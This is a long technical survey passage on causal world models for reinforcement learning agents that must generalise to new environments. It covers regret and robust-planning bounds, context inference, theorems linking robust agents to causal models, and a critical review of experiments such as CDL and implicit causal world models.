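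For the two flower pots, the list contains "water" and "don't water", each with a predicted value of 1. Suppose the agent gets a sealed pot for 10,000 episodes, with a new plant each time. It tries watering first, and every plant wilts. Under the algorithm's rule, the gap between the predicted value of 1 and the observed average of 0 becomes conclusive after 33 episodes, and the agent stops watering for good. It loses 33 plants, whereas choosing by coin toss in every episode would lose about 5,000.

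Over K episodes, the regret is at most on the order of √(C(D) · K), up to logarithms and a smaller term. C(D) is the smallest number of environments whose total probability exceeds 1 − 1/√K. If the most common environment has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, then C(D) is 7 for 10,000 episodes and 10 for a million. Without training beforehand, the usual bound is on the order of √(S·A·H·K) for S states, A actions and horizon H. With 20 two-valued features, four actions, a horizon of 10 and C(D) equal to 7, the list of policies makes the bound about 2,400 times smaller. Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better for every distribution of environments.

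Preparing the list takes on the order of C(D) · K training environments, which is 70,000 in the example with 10,000 episodes. C(D) counts environments, not policies, so it can be infinite even when two policies are enough. This happens with the greenhouses, where two policies that differ only on day four are enough for the whole family, but c varies continuously, so C(D) is infinite unless the user groups similar greenhouses together.

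The benefit of training can fade with time. Theorem 4.1 of Ye and colleagues describes a set of environments for which even knowing their exact probabilities cannot reduce the regret by more than a factor of 16 once K is large enough. They suspect the true factor is close to 1. The agent's knowledge from training is fixed, but it keeps gaining experience in the test environment and eventually learns more from that. This is consistent with the improvement by a factor of 2,400 because C(D) can grow with K. In a small finite family, C(D) stops growing, so the benefit can last.

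### If the agent can read what differs

Sometimes the user knows which quantity varies between environments, such as temperature or friction, and the agent can measure it on arrival. This quantity is called the context. An agent that treats the context as an ordinary input feature must train at many values of it. Chapman and colleagues' agent trains at only one value, but it also needs the derivatives of the transition probabilities and rewards with respect to the context.

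Their context-enhanced Bellman equation calculates values backward as usual, but replaces the unknown dynamics with straight-line approximations. Suppose watered soil is wet the next day with probability 0.9 · e^(−0.1t) in a greenhouse t degrees warmer than the training greenhouse. At t = 0, the agent sees a probability of 0.9 that falls by 0.09 per degree, so it predicts 0.9 − 0.09t.

| Degrees warmer | True probability | Straight-line prediction | Error | Error if the agent ignores temperature |
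|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.81 | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.72 | 0.017 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.546 | 0.45 | 0.096 | 0.354 |

Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error in the dynamics. Theorems 2 and 3 of Chapman and colleagues extend this quadratic growth to the values, and Theorem 4 then gives a guarantee for the plan. If the approximate and true values differ by less than δ for every policy considered, a policy within ε of the optimum in the approximate model is within 2δ + 2ε of the optimum in the real environment.

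The proofs need smooth dynamics, a context that stays fixed during an episode, and heavy discounting. If the dynamics neither enlarge nor shrink differences between states, and the policy's actions change as fast as the state does, the discount factor must be below 1/2, which limits planning to about two steps ahead. For random transitions, it must be below 1/4 if two states have no possible next state in common. But Chapman and colleagues measured an error that grew roughly with the square of the distance in a grid world with a discount factor of 0.9, so the quadratic rate seems to hold beyond the conditions the proof requires.

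Someone also has to supply the derivatives, for instance from equations of motion. When the transitions are deterministic, the agent can use the derivatives to create artificial training data by calculating how much to shift each recorded next state and reward. In several simulated control tasks, training on this data worked about as well as training in the neighbouring environments.

### If the agent has to infer what differs

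An agent that can't measure the context may be able to infer it while acting. This still counts as zero-shot because the agent doesn't interact with the test environment beforehand, but it takes its first steps without knowing the context.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds a context encoder to DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent that practises inside a learned model of its environment. The encoder turns a short window of recent observations and actions into a list of numbers, and is trained to make those numbers help predict the next observation. For example, if a ball falls unusually fast, the numbers come to reflect strong gravity.

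Theorem 1 of Röder and colleagues assumes that the dynamics change smoothly with the context, that observations far apart in time are nearly independent, and that the agent explores. Under these assumptions, a window whose length grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy captures nearly all the information about the context. They calculate that a typical control task needs a window of about 64 steps. They point out that the theorem concerns information about the context, not the policy's performance.

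The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the captured information with the differential entropy of the context c, which depends on the units in which c is measured. If c is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, its entropy is ln 0.1 = −2.3. Information is never negative, so an encoder that ignored all its inputs would satisfy the bound. If c is measured in percentage points instead, from −5 to 5, its entropy is +2.3, and the encoder must capture nearly that much information to satisfy the bound.

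In a test with a ball on a string, the agent trained with gravity and string length between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values. All the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 within this range. Well outside it, inference with the encoder helped, but the agent still lost most of its performance. It scored 0.37, 88% more than Röder and colleagues' version without an encoder and also more than models that received the true gravity and string length.

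A greenhouse agent doesn't have enough time to infer reliably which environment it is in. On wet, watered soil, a plant is healthy with probability 0.85 in environment 1 and 0.75 in environment 2. Telling the two apart with 95% reliability takes about 200 days with wet, watered soil, but an episode lasts five days.

A broken tap is much easier to detect. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes an agent that tracks such possibilities explicitly. A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent doesn't see the full state and plans with a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat each difference between environments as an intervention on some of the causal mechanisms, and the agent keeps a joint belief over states and interventions. Unlike Mutti and colleagues, they allow arrows between next-state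 features, so the plant may respond to the soil within a day.

Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 0.5 to the tap being broken. It waters, and the soil is dry the next day. This happens with probability 0.1 if the tap works and 0.8 if it is broken, so the probability that the tap is broken rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89. After a second dry day it is 0.98. A planner that anticipates these updates can also account for the value of a test, and may water on the first day partly to find out whether the tap works.

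Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem is that the best value remains a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. In the flower pot example, if the agent believes with probability p that its pot has a drainage hole, watering is worth p and not watering is worth 1 − p. The best value is the larger of the two, a V-shaped function with its minimum of ½ at p = ½. In general, the value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, and the best value is the maximum over all plans. Standard POMDP planning algorithms rely on this shape, so they still apply, although the number of linear pieces can grow very quickly with the horizon.

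The theorem gives no bound on the planning loss or on the amount of data needed. The agent also needs a causal model, a set of possible interventions and a prior probability for each. If these are right, the plan is the best possible on average, but its loss in a rare environment can still be large.

### If the worst case matters

In robust planning, the user specifies a set of models around a central one, without assigning them probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set. If the central model is the shared dynamics and the set contains every model within L1 distance λ of it, the set includes every environment in the family. Most of the literature measures the set's radius σ in total variation, which is half the L1 distance, so σ = λ/2.

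The planner works backwards as usual, with a minimum inside the maximum:

V_h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + min over models P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ].

The minimum over this kind of set is easy to find, because the worst model moves a probability of σ from the best next states to the worst one. In the greenhouses, σ is 0.05. At the last transition, the best next state is worth 1 more than the worst, so the move lowers the plan's value by 0.05. At each of the three earlier transitions, the difference is 1.5 and the reduction is 0.075. Starting from wet soil and a healthy plant, the plan is worth 4.05 in the shared dynamics and at least 4.05 − 0.275 = 3.775 in any model in the set. In the actual family, an agent that waters every day never gets less than 3.85.

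The guaranteed minimum is a little too low because the set of models is assumed to be rectangular, which means the worst case can combine the most harmful transitions for each state and action separately. The resulting model can dry out the soil one day and harm the plant the next, which no real greenhouse in the family does. Dropping this assumption would make the set more realistic, but finding the best policy would then be NP-hard, according to *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all cases.

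The robust policy's planning loss has the same upper bound as the ordinary plan's. Any model in the set is within 2λ of the test environment, so a policy's value differs between them by at most λH(H − 1)/2. The policy that is best in the test environment therefore has a worst-case value at most that much below its value there. The robust policy's worst-case value is at least as high as the best policy's, and its value in the test environment is at least its own worst-case value. For the greenhouses the bound is again 1.0.

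Robust planning maximizes the lowest reward, but this can also increase the loss in other environments. In the greenhouses with normal and low water pressure, each watering has a penalty equal to the value of 0.2 healthy days and adds 0.35 at normal pressure or 0.15 at low pressure. If only watered days are uncertain, the robust planner never waters, because watering loses 0.05 in the worst case. At normal pressure, it therefore misses a gain of 0.15 on each of the first three days. An agent that always waters on those days loses at most 0.05 a day, and only at low pressure. Mutti and colleagues want a small planning loss in every environment, so in this example their goal favors watering on those days, while robust planning favors never watering.

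Robustness need not take more data. With a sampler for the central model, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that finding a robust policy to within ε takes on the order of

S·A / ((1 − γ)² · ε²) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ }

draws, and that no method can do better, up to logarithms. Ordinary planning takes S·A/((1 − γ)³ · ε²), so the robust problem is never harder, and with γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 it takes a fifth of the data. In the worst model, a share σ of the probability moves to the worst state at every step, so the advantage of a good state dies out after about 1/σ steps, and there is less of the future to estimate. The choice of distance matters, though. For sets defined by the χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, Shi and colleagues show that the robust problem can take far more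 data than the ordinary one.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) still lists this rate as the best possible for sets defined by L_p distances, which include L1. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for rewards averaged over an unlimited time, with total-variation sets. In that setting, robustness adds a term only when the allowed error is small compared with the radius times a measure of how much the starting state matters. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists tight bounds for broad classes of sets as an open question.

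With H in place of 1/(1 − γ), an error of one healthy day, and constants and logarithms ignored, Shi and colleagues' robust rate comes to about 1,000 draws for the greenhouses. Mutti and colleagues' rate for environments without features comes to 48 million, but their estimate can be used for every reward function rather than only one. The robust rate also grows with the number of states, which doubles with each two-valued feature, so a sparse graph does not reduce it.

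The agent can use the average of the training environments as its central model, sampling from it by picking one of them at random for each draw. This requires no causal graph, and the training environments need not be diverse or evenly spread. However, the radius around the central model must be large enough to cover the test environment, and no finite test can establish such a radius for an unrestricted family of environments.

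For continuous quantities, a set based on the Wasserstein distance is often more sensible. Neufeld and Sester (2023), in *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision*, problems, prove that the best value in the true environment exceeds the robust value by at most

2 · L_r · ε · (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ · L_P)),

where ε is now the radius and L_r and L_P limit how fast the reward and the true dynamics change with the state and action. The robust policy earns at least the robust value, so this is also a bound on its planning loss.

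In the greenhouses where soil moisture falls by exactly 10 or 12 points a day, the L1 distance between the dynamics is 2 when the bins are narrow, so the simulation lemma gives no useful bound. In Wasserstein distance, both dynamics are within 1 point of a model with a daily fall of 11. If the daily reward is the moisture divided by 100, then L_r = 0.01, and if the agent measures water in points of moisture, then L_P = 1. With γ = 0.8, Neufeld and Sester's bound is 0.9, compared with a maximum total reward of 5.

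### Choosing a route

| Situation | Route | What it guarantees | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only features that never affect the reward differ | Invariant prediction | Accurate values in every environment, if the learned description is accurate | Exponential search; one reward at a time |
| Rare failures are acceptable | OMERM | Close to the best average | Often thousands of random environments |
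| Rare failures are acceptable, but there are only records | PERM or PPPO | Close to the best average, apart from gaps in the records | Labels; records of good actions in each environment |
| The agent can repeat the task on site | Policy collection-elimination | Regret on the order of √(C(D) · K) | Losses in early episodes |
| The agent can measure what differs | Context-enhanced Bellman equation | Error that grows with the square of the distance | Derivatives; smooth dynamics |
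| Differences show quickly during an episode | Causal POMDP or context encoder | Best average for a correct belief (POMDP); no bound on the loss (encoder) | A list of possible changes, or varied training |
| Reward must not fall below a minimum | Robust planning | A minimum in every environment within the radius | Lower reward elsewhere; a known radius |

It usually makes sense to check first whether the agent can measure the difference, because a difference it can observe need not count as model error. For the broken tap, someone can test the tap before the agent starts. If nobody can, the agent can water on the first day and check the soil on the second. If it has to fix the whole schedule in advance, the right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When water is free, the agent should water, since this does no harm where the tap is broken. When water is too expensive to waste,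 robust planning is better, even though it forgoes healthy plants where the tap works.

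## Whether an agent that generalises must have a causal model

The theorem of Mutti and colleagues shows that an agent can use a causal model to plan well in a new environment. It leaves open whether an agent could do as well without such a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action in every state. Many people nevertheless read the 1970 theorem as proof that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

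### One decision under many shifts

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more precise result for an agent that makes a single decision. The reward depends on the decision and on the state of the world, but the decision must not affect any variable that in turn affects the reward. The result therefore covers labelling an image but not watering a plant.

Environments differ by local interventions, each of which changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Such a rule can fix the soil at "wet", swap wet and dry, or add two degrees to the temperature. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with given probabilities. The agent knows which mixture applies before it decides. Richens and Everitt also require that no single policy is best under every distribution, because otherwise an agent could do well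 everywhere without knowing anything about the world.

- Theorem 1: for almost all such tasks, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the reward, including variables that the agent never observes.
- Theorem 2: if the agent's expected reward is at most δ below the best in every mixture, its policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing.
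- Theorem 3: a causal model whose probabilities are all within a small ε of the truth is enough to find policies whose loss is proportional to ε. This is the single-decision counterpart of the simulation lemma.

"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the reward, not its average, does not affect the best decision, so the agent's policies contain no information about it.

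### How a switch in the decision reveals a probability

A greenhouse version of Richens and Everitt's two-variable example shows how the proof works. Each morning an agent guesses whether a plant is healthy, without seeing it, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. The soil is wet on 60% of mornings. The plant responds to the soil within hours. It is healthy with probability 0.8 if the soil is wet and 0.3 if it is dry.

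Records of soil and plants do not show which affects the other. The records would look the same if 60% of plants were healthy and the plants affected the soil, with wet soil under 80% of healthy plants and 30% of unhealthy ones. The two models give different predictions only when someone intervenes. If someone dries the soil, 30% of plants are healthy, so the agent should guess "unhealthy". An agent that wrongly believed plants affect the soil would still expect 60% to be healthy, so it would guess "healthy" and be right 30% of the time instead of 70%.

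An observer who knows the reward function can recover the right model from an optimal agent's guesses. Suppose the observer tells the agent that, with probability q, someone has wetted the soil, and that otherwise someone has made the plant unhealthy directly. If the plant is healthy with probability 0.8 after the soil is wetted, its overall probability of being healthy is 0.8q. As q rises, the agent switches its guess from "unhealthy" to "healthy" when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. The observer doesn't know the 0.8 but sees where the agent switches, and can calculate it as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

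| Intervention with probability q | Otherwise | Switch at q | What the observer calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet the soil | Make the plant unhealthy | 0.625 | Healthy on wet soil: 0.8 |
| Dry the soil | Make the plant healthy | 0.714 | Unhealthy on dry soil: 0.7 |
| Leave the soil alone | Make the plant unhealthy | 0.833 | Healthy overall: 0.6 |

The first two rows show that the soil affects the plant, because the chance of health is 0.8 when the soil is wet and 0.3 when it is dry. The third row gives the probability w that the soil is wet, since 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.6 and so w = 0.6. In larger graphs the proof works backwards in the same way, from the reward to its causes and then to their causes.

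An agent that is slightly worse than optimal may switch too early or too late. If it is allowed to lose up to 0.05 in expected reward, the switch in the first row can come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer's estimate lies between 0.76 and 0.84. If the permitted loss is 0.1, the estimate lies between 0.73 and 0.89. If the soil changed the plant's chances by only 0.03, the observer might not detect the arrow.

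### What the 2024 theorems leave out

The condition that decisions do not affect the environment excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change its environment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

The set of shifts is a more serious restriction. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including interventions that set the plant's health directly. Greenhouses in the kind of family Mutti and colleagues study vary far less. In the original family, an agent that waters every day loses at most 0.1 healthy days in any greenhouse. It needs no model, so good performance on one reward in a narrow family does not imply causal knowledge.

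Telling the agent about the shift also matters. Richens and Everitt argue that their theorems cover agents that are not told, because an agent that does well without this information could receive it and ignore it. This is correct, but an agent that does well without it over the full set of shifts may not exist. In the guessing task, one intervention makes the plant healthy and another makes it unhealthy. An agent that cannot tell which happened must lose at least ½ in one of the two cases, just like the agent with the two flower pots. The theorems therefore do not show that an agent needs a causal graph in the problem Mutti and colleagues pose, where the family is narrow and nobody tells the agent which environment it has entered.

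### When actions change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the first restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means an action affects the reward through the environment, as watering does. They prove that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in this case too, and apply the result to sequential problems where the agent observes only part of the state.

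A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes the conditions of the method. The observer needs the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, and must know all the variables, the reward function and the probabilities of whatever the action affects directly. In the paper's example, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it earns a reward for wet grass, but using the sprinkler reduces the reward. The observer must already know the action's direct effect, which here is how the sprinkler and rain wet the grass, and can then infer from the agent's policies how the month affects the rain.

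This requirement is weaker in sequential problems. The observer looks at two consecutive time steps and treats the earlier action as an ordinary variable, so the method can recover its effects on the next step. In a greenhouse where watering acts overnight, the observer would not need to know the effects of watering in advance. But the same-day reward must depend directly on the action, and the best action for that reward must vary with the state. A reward for healthy plants does not meet this condition, because watering does not affect the plants that day. Subtracting a charge for water would not help, because the best action for the same-day reward would then always be not to water.

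The computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the workshop proof covers only optimal agents. The natural next step, according to *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), is to look for settings that allow scalable algorithms.

### New goals need less than new environments

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed dynamics. The agent observes every state and can reach each one from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "wet soil, then a healthy plant", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

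They prove that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the soil in a greenhouse is wet with probability 0.9 after watering. If an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1) on goals of depth 51, an observer can determine this probability from the agent to within 0.063. At depth 201, the observer can determine it to within 0.032. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the observer can determine it to within 0.03 using goals of depth 2,001. Relative errors can be larger for rare transitions. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error at depth 51 and δ = 0.1 can be 0.021, about twice the probability itself.

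The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose the agent must choose with its first action between "more than k" and "at most k", and succeeds if the number of times the soil is wet after 50 waterings matches its choice. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 44 and "at most k" from k = 45, which suggests that the probability of a watering leaving the soil wet is about 45/50 = 0.9.

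Agents whose goals concern only the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for all such goals gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model still had a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

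Because the guarantee of Mutti and colleagues covers every reward function, it also ties a policy to the dynamics. Suppose an agent plans with the exact shared dynamics and earns 1 for each healthy day, minus a penalty for each watering. On day one it waters if the penalty is below 0.35. If it earns 1 for each day of wet soil instead, it waters if the penalty is below 0.7. Dividing the first threshold by the second gives 0.5, the effect of wet soil on the plant's chances of being healthy. An agent that watered regardless of the reward would not reveal these numbers, but it would also fail once the penalty became large.

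Generalising to new environments takes more knowledge than planning in one. Richens and colleagues point out that a table of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal in one environment, but usually does not show which of two simultaneous features affects the other. The two models of soil and plant in the guessing task have the same joint probabilities, and give different predictions only when someone intervenes on one of the features. An agent that must handle such interventions needs to know which feature affects the other.

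In the environments of Mutti and colleagues, all causal arrows run from today to tomorrow, so this ambiguity does not arise. The agent instead has to know which effects will carry over to other environments. A perfect transition table for environment 1 includes the direct benefit of watering but does not show that watering harms plants in environment 2.

### A model in the behaviour or a graph in the design

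All these theorems concern what an observer could calculate from a policy. They do not require the designer to run independence tests or give the agent a graph. In the guessing task, a lookup table with the right guess for every q would suffice. An observer could calculate the probability 0.8 from the table's switch at 0.625, although nothing in the table represents the soil. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The encoded model is also not always a causal graph. Kori and Russo observe that this literature often treats a world model simply as a transition model.

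This is a good argument for training an agent on a wide range of environments and goals without an explicit graph. If an agent cannot be robust without causal knowledge, any training that makes it robust must also give it that knowledge. The designer can train for performance directly, without choosing features, a threshold for weak arrows or a test that might miss an exclusive-or. Neural networks can also exploit regularities that a causal graph does not express. Richens and Everitt mention a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, yet developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training. An explicit graph may add little even when it is correct. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports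 that a correct graph had no direct effect when the agents observed everything, although it helped under partial observation and changes of layout.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption of "training that succeeds". The theorems start with an agent that is already robust and do not show how to produce one. Richens and Everitt themselves warn that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. For example, a larger network would not help an agent learn the causal model from the records of the gardener who waters exactly when the soil is dry. Broad training helps if it includes variation that breaks such links, which more data alone need not provide. High training scores do not show that the links have been broken, because a model with the causal arrow reversed also predicts every ordinary morning correctly.

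A sparse explicit graph also leaves the agent fewer probabilities to learn in training, and a correct graph can reduce the data it needs after a change. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a cause and its effect after an intervention, and finds that the model with the correct direction adapts much faster if the intervention was on the cause. Such an intervention changes only the cause's own distribution, so the rest of the correct model remains valid, whereas both parts of a model with the arrow reversed generally have to change.

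The choice therefore depends partly on what the designer can vary and observe. If a simulator can produce greenhouses with every relevant fault using little compute, broad training may be easier than specifying the right features. With three real greenhouses, known features and a sampler, an explicit graph makes better use of limited data. The graph is also easier to repair. If an inspector finds a broken tap, someone can lower the probability of wet soil after watering from 0.9 to 0.2 and have the agent replan, without first extracting a model from its behaviour.

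## What experiments show

An explicit graph is worth the effort only if it improves plans or reduces the data needed. Experiments on this question differ in what they change between training and testing: the states the agent meets, the layout, the appearance of objects or the rules by which they move. Each change tests a different assumption of the theory.

### The simulated people

Mutti and colleagues tried their method on artificial people. Each person is an environment with two state features, weight (W) and academic performance (A). Each week the person chooses an amount of physical training (P), sleep (S), study (St), vegetables (D) and caffeine (C). All seven features take the values 0, 1 or 2, for below average, average and above average. In the shared dynamics, next week's academic performance and weight vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 around

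A + 0.2·D + 0.5·S + 0.8·St − 0.8 and W − 0.5·D − 0.5·P + 1.

The shared graph therefore has seven of the 14 possible arrows. Each person's random noise, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, applies to all 14 coefficients. The agent practises on three people, and the whole experiment runs ten times.

The agent recovered the intended graph exactly and estimated the shared dynamics to within an L1 distance of about 0.05. It also estimated the best achievable value for an unseen person with a small error.

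The exact recovery of the seven intended arrows is surprising. Every person has all 14 arrows, so by the paper's definition the shared graph has 14 as well. The agent can recover only the intended seven if its test misses the unintended effects, and no detection threshold separates the two groups cleanly. The weakest intended effect, of diet on academic performance, has a coefficient of 0.2, while unintended effects are typically around 0.1. If the test finds exactly those effects whose coefficient exceeds a threshold, the best threshold is about 0.1. In 40% of randomly drawn groups of three, at least one person's diet effect falls below it, and the intersection loses the arrow. In 20% of groups, some unintended effect exceeds it in all three people. The agent would get the intended graph in slightly less than half of all groups, so the result in the paper may be partly due to which people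 were drawn. More people would remove the unintended arrows, but with ten people the diet arrow would disappear 82% of the time.

The error of 0.05 is easier to understand because it comes from an uneven training set. A coefficient averaged over three people typically differs from its shared value by 0.1/√3, or about 0.06. Appendix B of the paper also gives a constant of 1 in the shared equation for weight but 0.8 in the personal ones. If this is not a misprint, the difference shifts everyone's weight in the same direction and violates evenness however many people take part.

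The simulation shows that the method can work for a typical unseen person when its assumptions hold only roughly, but it does not test the theorem's bound. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so an infinite family contains arbitrarily unusual people, and the residual approaches its maximum of 2. Even with a residual of 0.1, the published error term for five weeks would be about 980,000, because academic performance has four parents and each feature has three values.

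The experiment also has no baseline. The sparse model's probability tables have 108 rows, compared with 4,374 for a dense model, in which both state features depend on everything. The dense model is still small enough to learn, and comparing the two would have shown whether the graph improved the estimates or only reduced the data required.

### Causal Dynamics Learning

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, made that comparison, with neural networks in place of tables. Their method, CDL, decides on each arrow with a single test. It forecasts a next-state feature Y[j] once from all current features and once from all of them except X[z], and then averages

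log [ p(Y[j] | all current features) / p(Y[j] | all except X[z]) ]

over recorded transitions. This average is the conditional mutual information. If it exceeds a threshold, CDL keeps the arrow.

In environment 1 of the greenhouses, with uniform draws, the score is 0.13 for the arrow from soil to plant and 0.007 for the direct effect of watering. The watering effect is a fifth as strong, but its score is much less than a fifth as large because the score is roughly proportional to the square of the strength. For the exclusive-or plant, both arrows score log 2, or 0.69, so CDL would find the arrows that Algorithm 2 misses.

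Holding everything else fixed can also hide a real arrow when two features carry the same information. In the records of the gardener who waters exactly when the soil is dry, anyone who knows the watering can infer the soil, and vice versa, so leaving out either one doesn't make predictions worse. Both scores are zero, and CDL would drop both arrows, although at least one of them is real. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness and no redundant features. They also assume that the state is fully observed and that next-state features do not affect one another within a step, much as Mutti and colleagues do.

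A direct implementation would need a separate network for every pair of features. Wang and colleagues instead train one network per next-state feature, randomly masking its inputs so that it can make both forecasts.

The experiments tested CDL in two simulators. In the first, ten objects have colours and positions, and recolouring one object changes the colours of others according to a hidden graph. In the second, a robot arm works at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, and a cube and three markers that move at random. The main comparison method for finding causal arrows was a regularized model, which learns which inputs to use and is penalized for each one it uses.

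| Share of possible arrows classified correctly | CDL | Regularized model |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects, collider graph | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Coloured objects, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Coloured objects, full graph | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Robot arm | 90.2% | 84.4% |

The robot's graph has 552 possible arrows, so 90.2% still means about 54 mistakes.

Wang and colleagues created unseen states by moving the objects or markers to positions that never occurred in training, and scored the predictions for the other variables. All methods did about equally well on familiar states. CDL was nearly as accurate on unseen states, while the accuracy of models that use every input fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex settings. CDL's policies also held up best on unseen states in tasks such as lifting and stacking the cube.

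This gain comes from the graph, since all methods learned from the same transitions and one dense baseline had CDL's architecture without the masks. But the test favours a sparse model because it changed only variables that had no effect on the ones being scored, and a model that does not use a marker cannot make a mistake because of it. The dynamics stayed the same, so the residual was zero. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn a useful sparse graph from data, but it provides no evidence about diversity, evenness or a residual above zero.

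How the robot collected its data made little difference to the graph's accuracy. CDL rewards the robot for visiting states where the dense forecast is more accurate than the sparse one, since the graph is probably wrong there. This gave 90.2% accuracy after 1.8 million transitions, compared with 89.1% for choosing among the robot's skills at random. Both methods produce data with many different actions, which recordings of experts usually lack.

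### Better graphs or more varied data

Data that reveal a correct causal graph also tend to be good training data for any model, so a comparison that doesn't account for this can make gains from the data look like gains from the graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* separates the two effects more carefully than most work.

The researchers recorded teams of simulated agents in three tasks: opening two doors in the right order, reaching goals without colliding, and passing each other in a narrow corridor. At every step, each agent acted at random with probability σ and otherwise followed an expert policy. The researchers then trained several networks to predict the next state. One, ICWM, gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how clearly a causal-discovery algorithm links that input to the next state. Another, AWM, is an ordinary network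 that receives no causal graph.

When the agents later followed an adversarial policy unlike anything in the recordings, networks trained with more randomness (high σ) had prediction errors up to a hundred times smaller than networks trained with less (low σ). The recovered graphs also became more accurate as σ rose, which suggests but does not prove that better graphs cause better predictions.

An analysis of 1,240 trained models contradicts that conclusion. Among comparable runs, graph error and prediction error had a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation was 0.69 for AWM, which is never given the graph. With σ held fixed, it was −0.01. Like age in the clinic example, σ is a common cause of two things that do not affect each other. With the same fully observed data, ICWM had no significant advantage over AWM on average.

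This null result comes from an average over all tasks and all values of σ, which can hide gains in particular settings. Elsewhere in the same paper, ICWM's error is about a tenth of AWM's in two of the three tasks at σ = 0.99. The mask is also coarse, because it gives each input one weight for the whole prediction, set by that input's strongest link to any part of the next state. In a greenhouse where soil affects the plant and watering affects the soil, the mask would keep soil and watering as inputs to both forecasts and remove only the plant's current health. In the two-door task it kept 21 or 22 of 29 inputs. CDL and the method of Mutti and colleagues instead choose inputs separately for each next-state feature, so the null result may not apply to them.

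A smaller study in the same paper, on tic-tac-toe, supports this reading. Some of its networks did predict each square from its own set of inputs. In those networks, graphs found by causal discovery worked about as well as the true one, provided the data contained some random moves. Wrong graphs with the same number of arrows did worse in every run, and after a million games their errors were 10,000 to 100,000 times as large. A network that applied the graph only to its internal code made the same errors with every graph.

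### What makes data varied

Random moves take the game to new positions and also show different actions in the same position. To separate these effects, the researchers built training sets with the same boards as the randomized sets, but with the expert's move on every board. In every comparison between sets with the same boards, networks trained on the randomized moves predicted unfamiliar moves better. Training sets that varied the moves only on the few boards of the expert game also worked surprisingly well, at least for networks with the causal mask.

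Mutti and colleagues get this variation from their sampler. Much of the benefit attributed to causal models may therefore come from variation in the data, which also helps a dense network.

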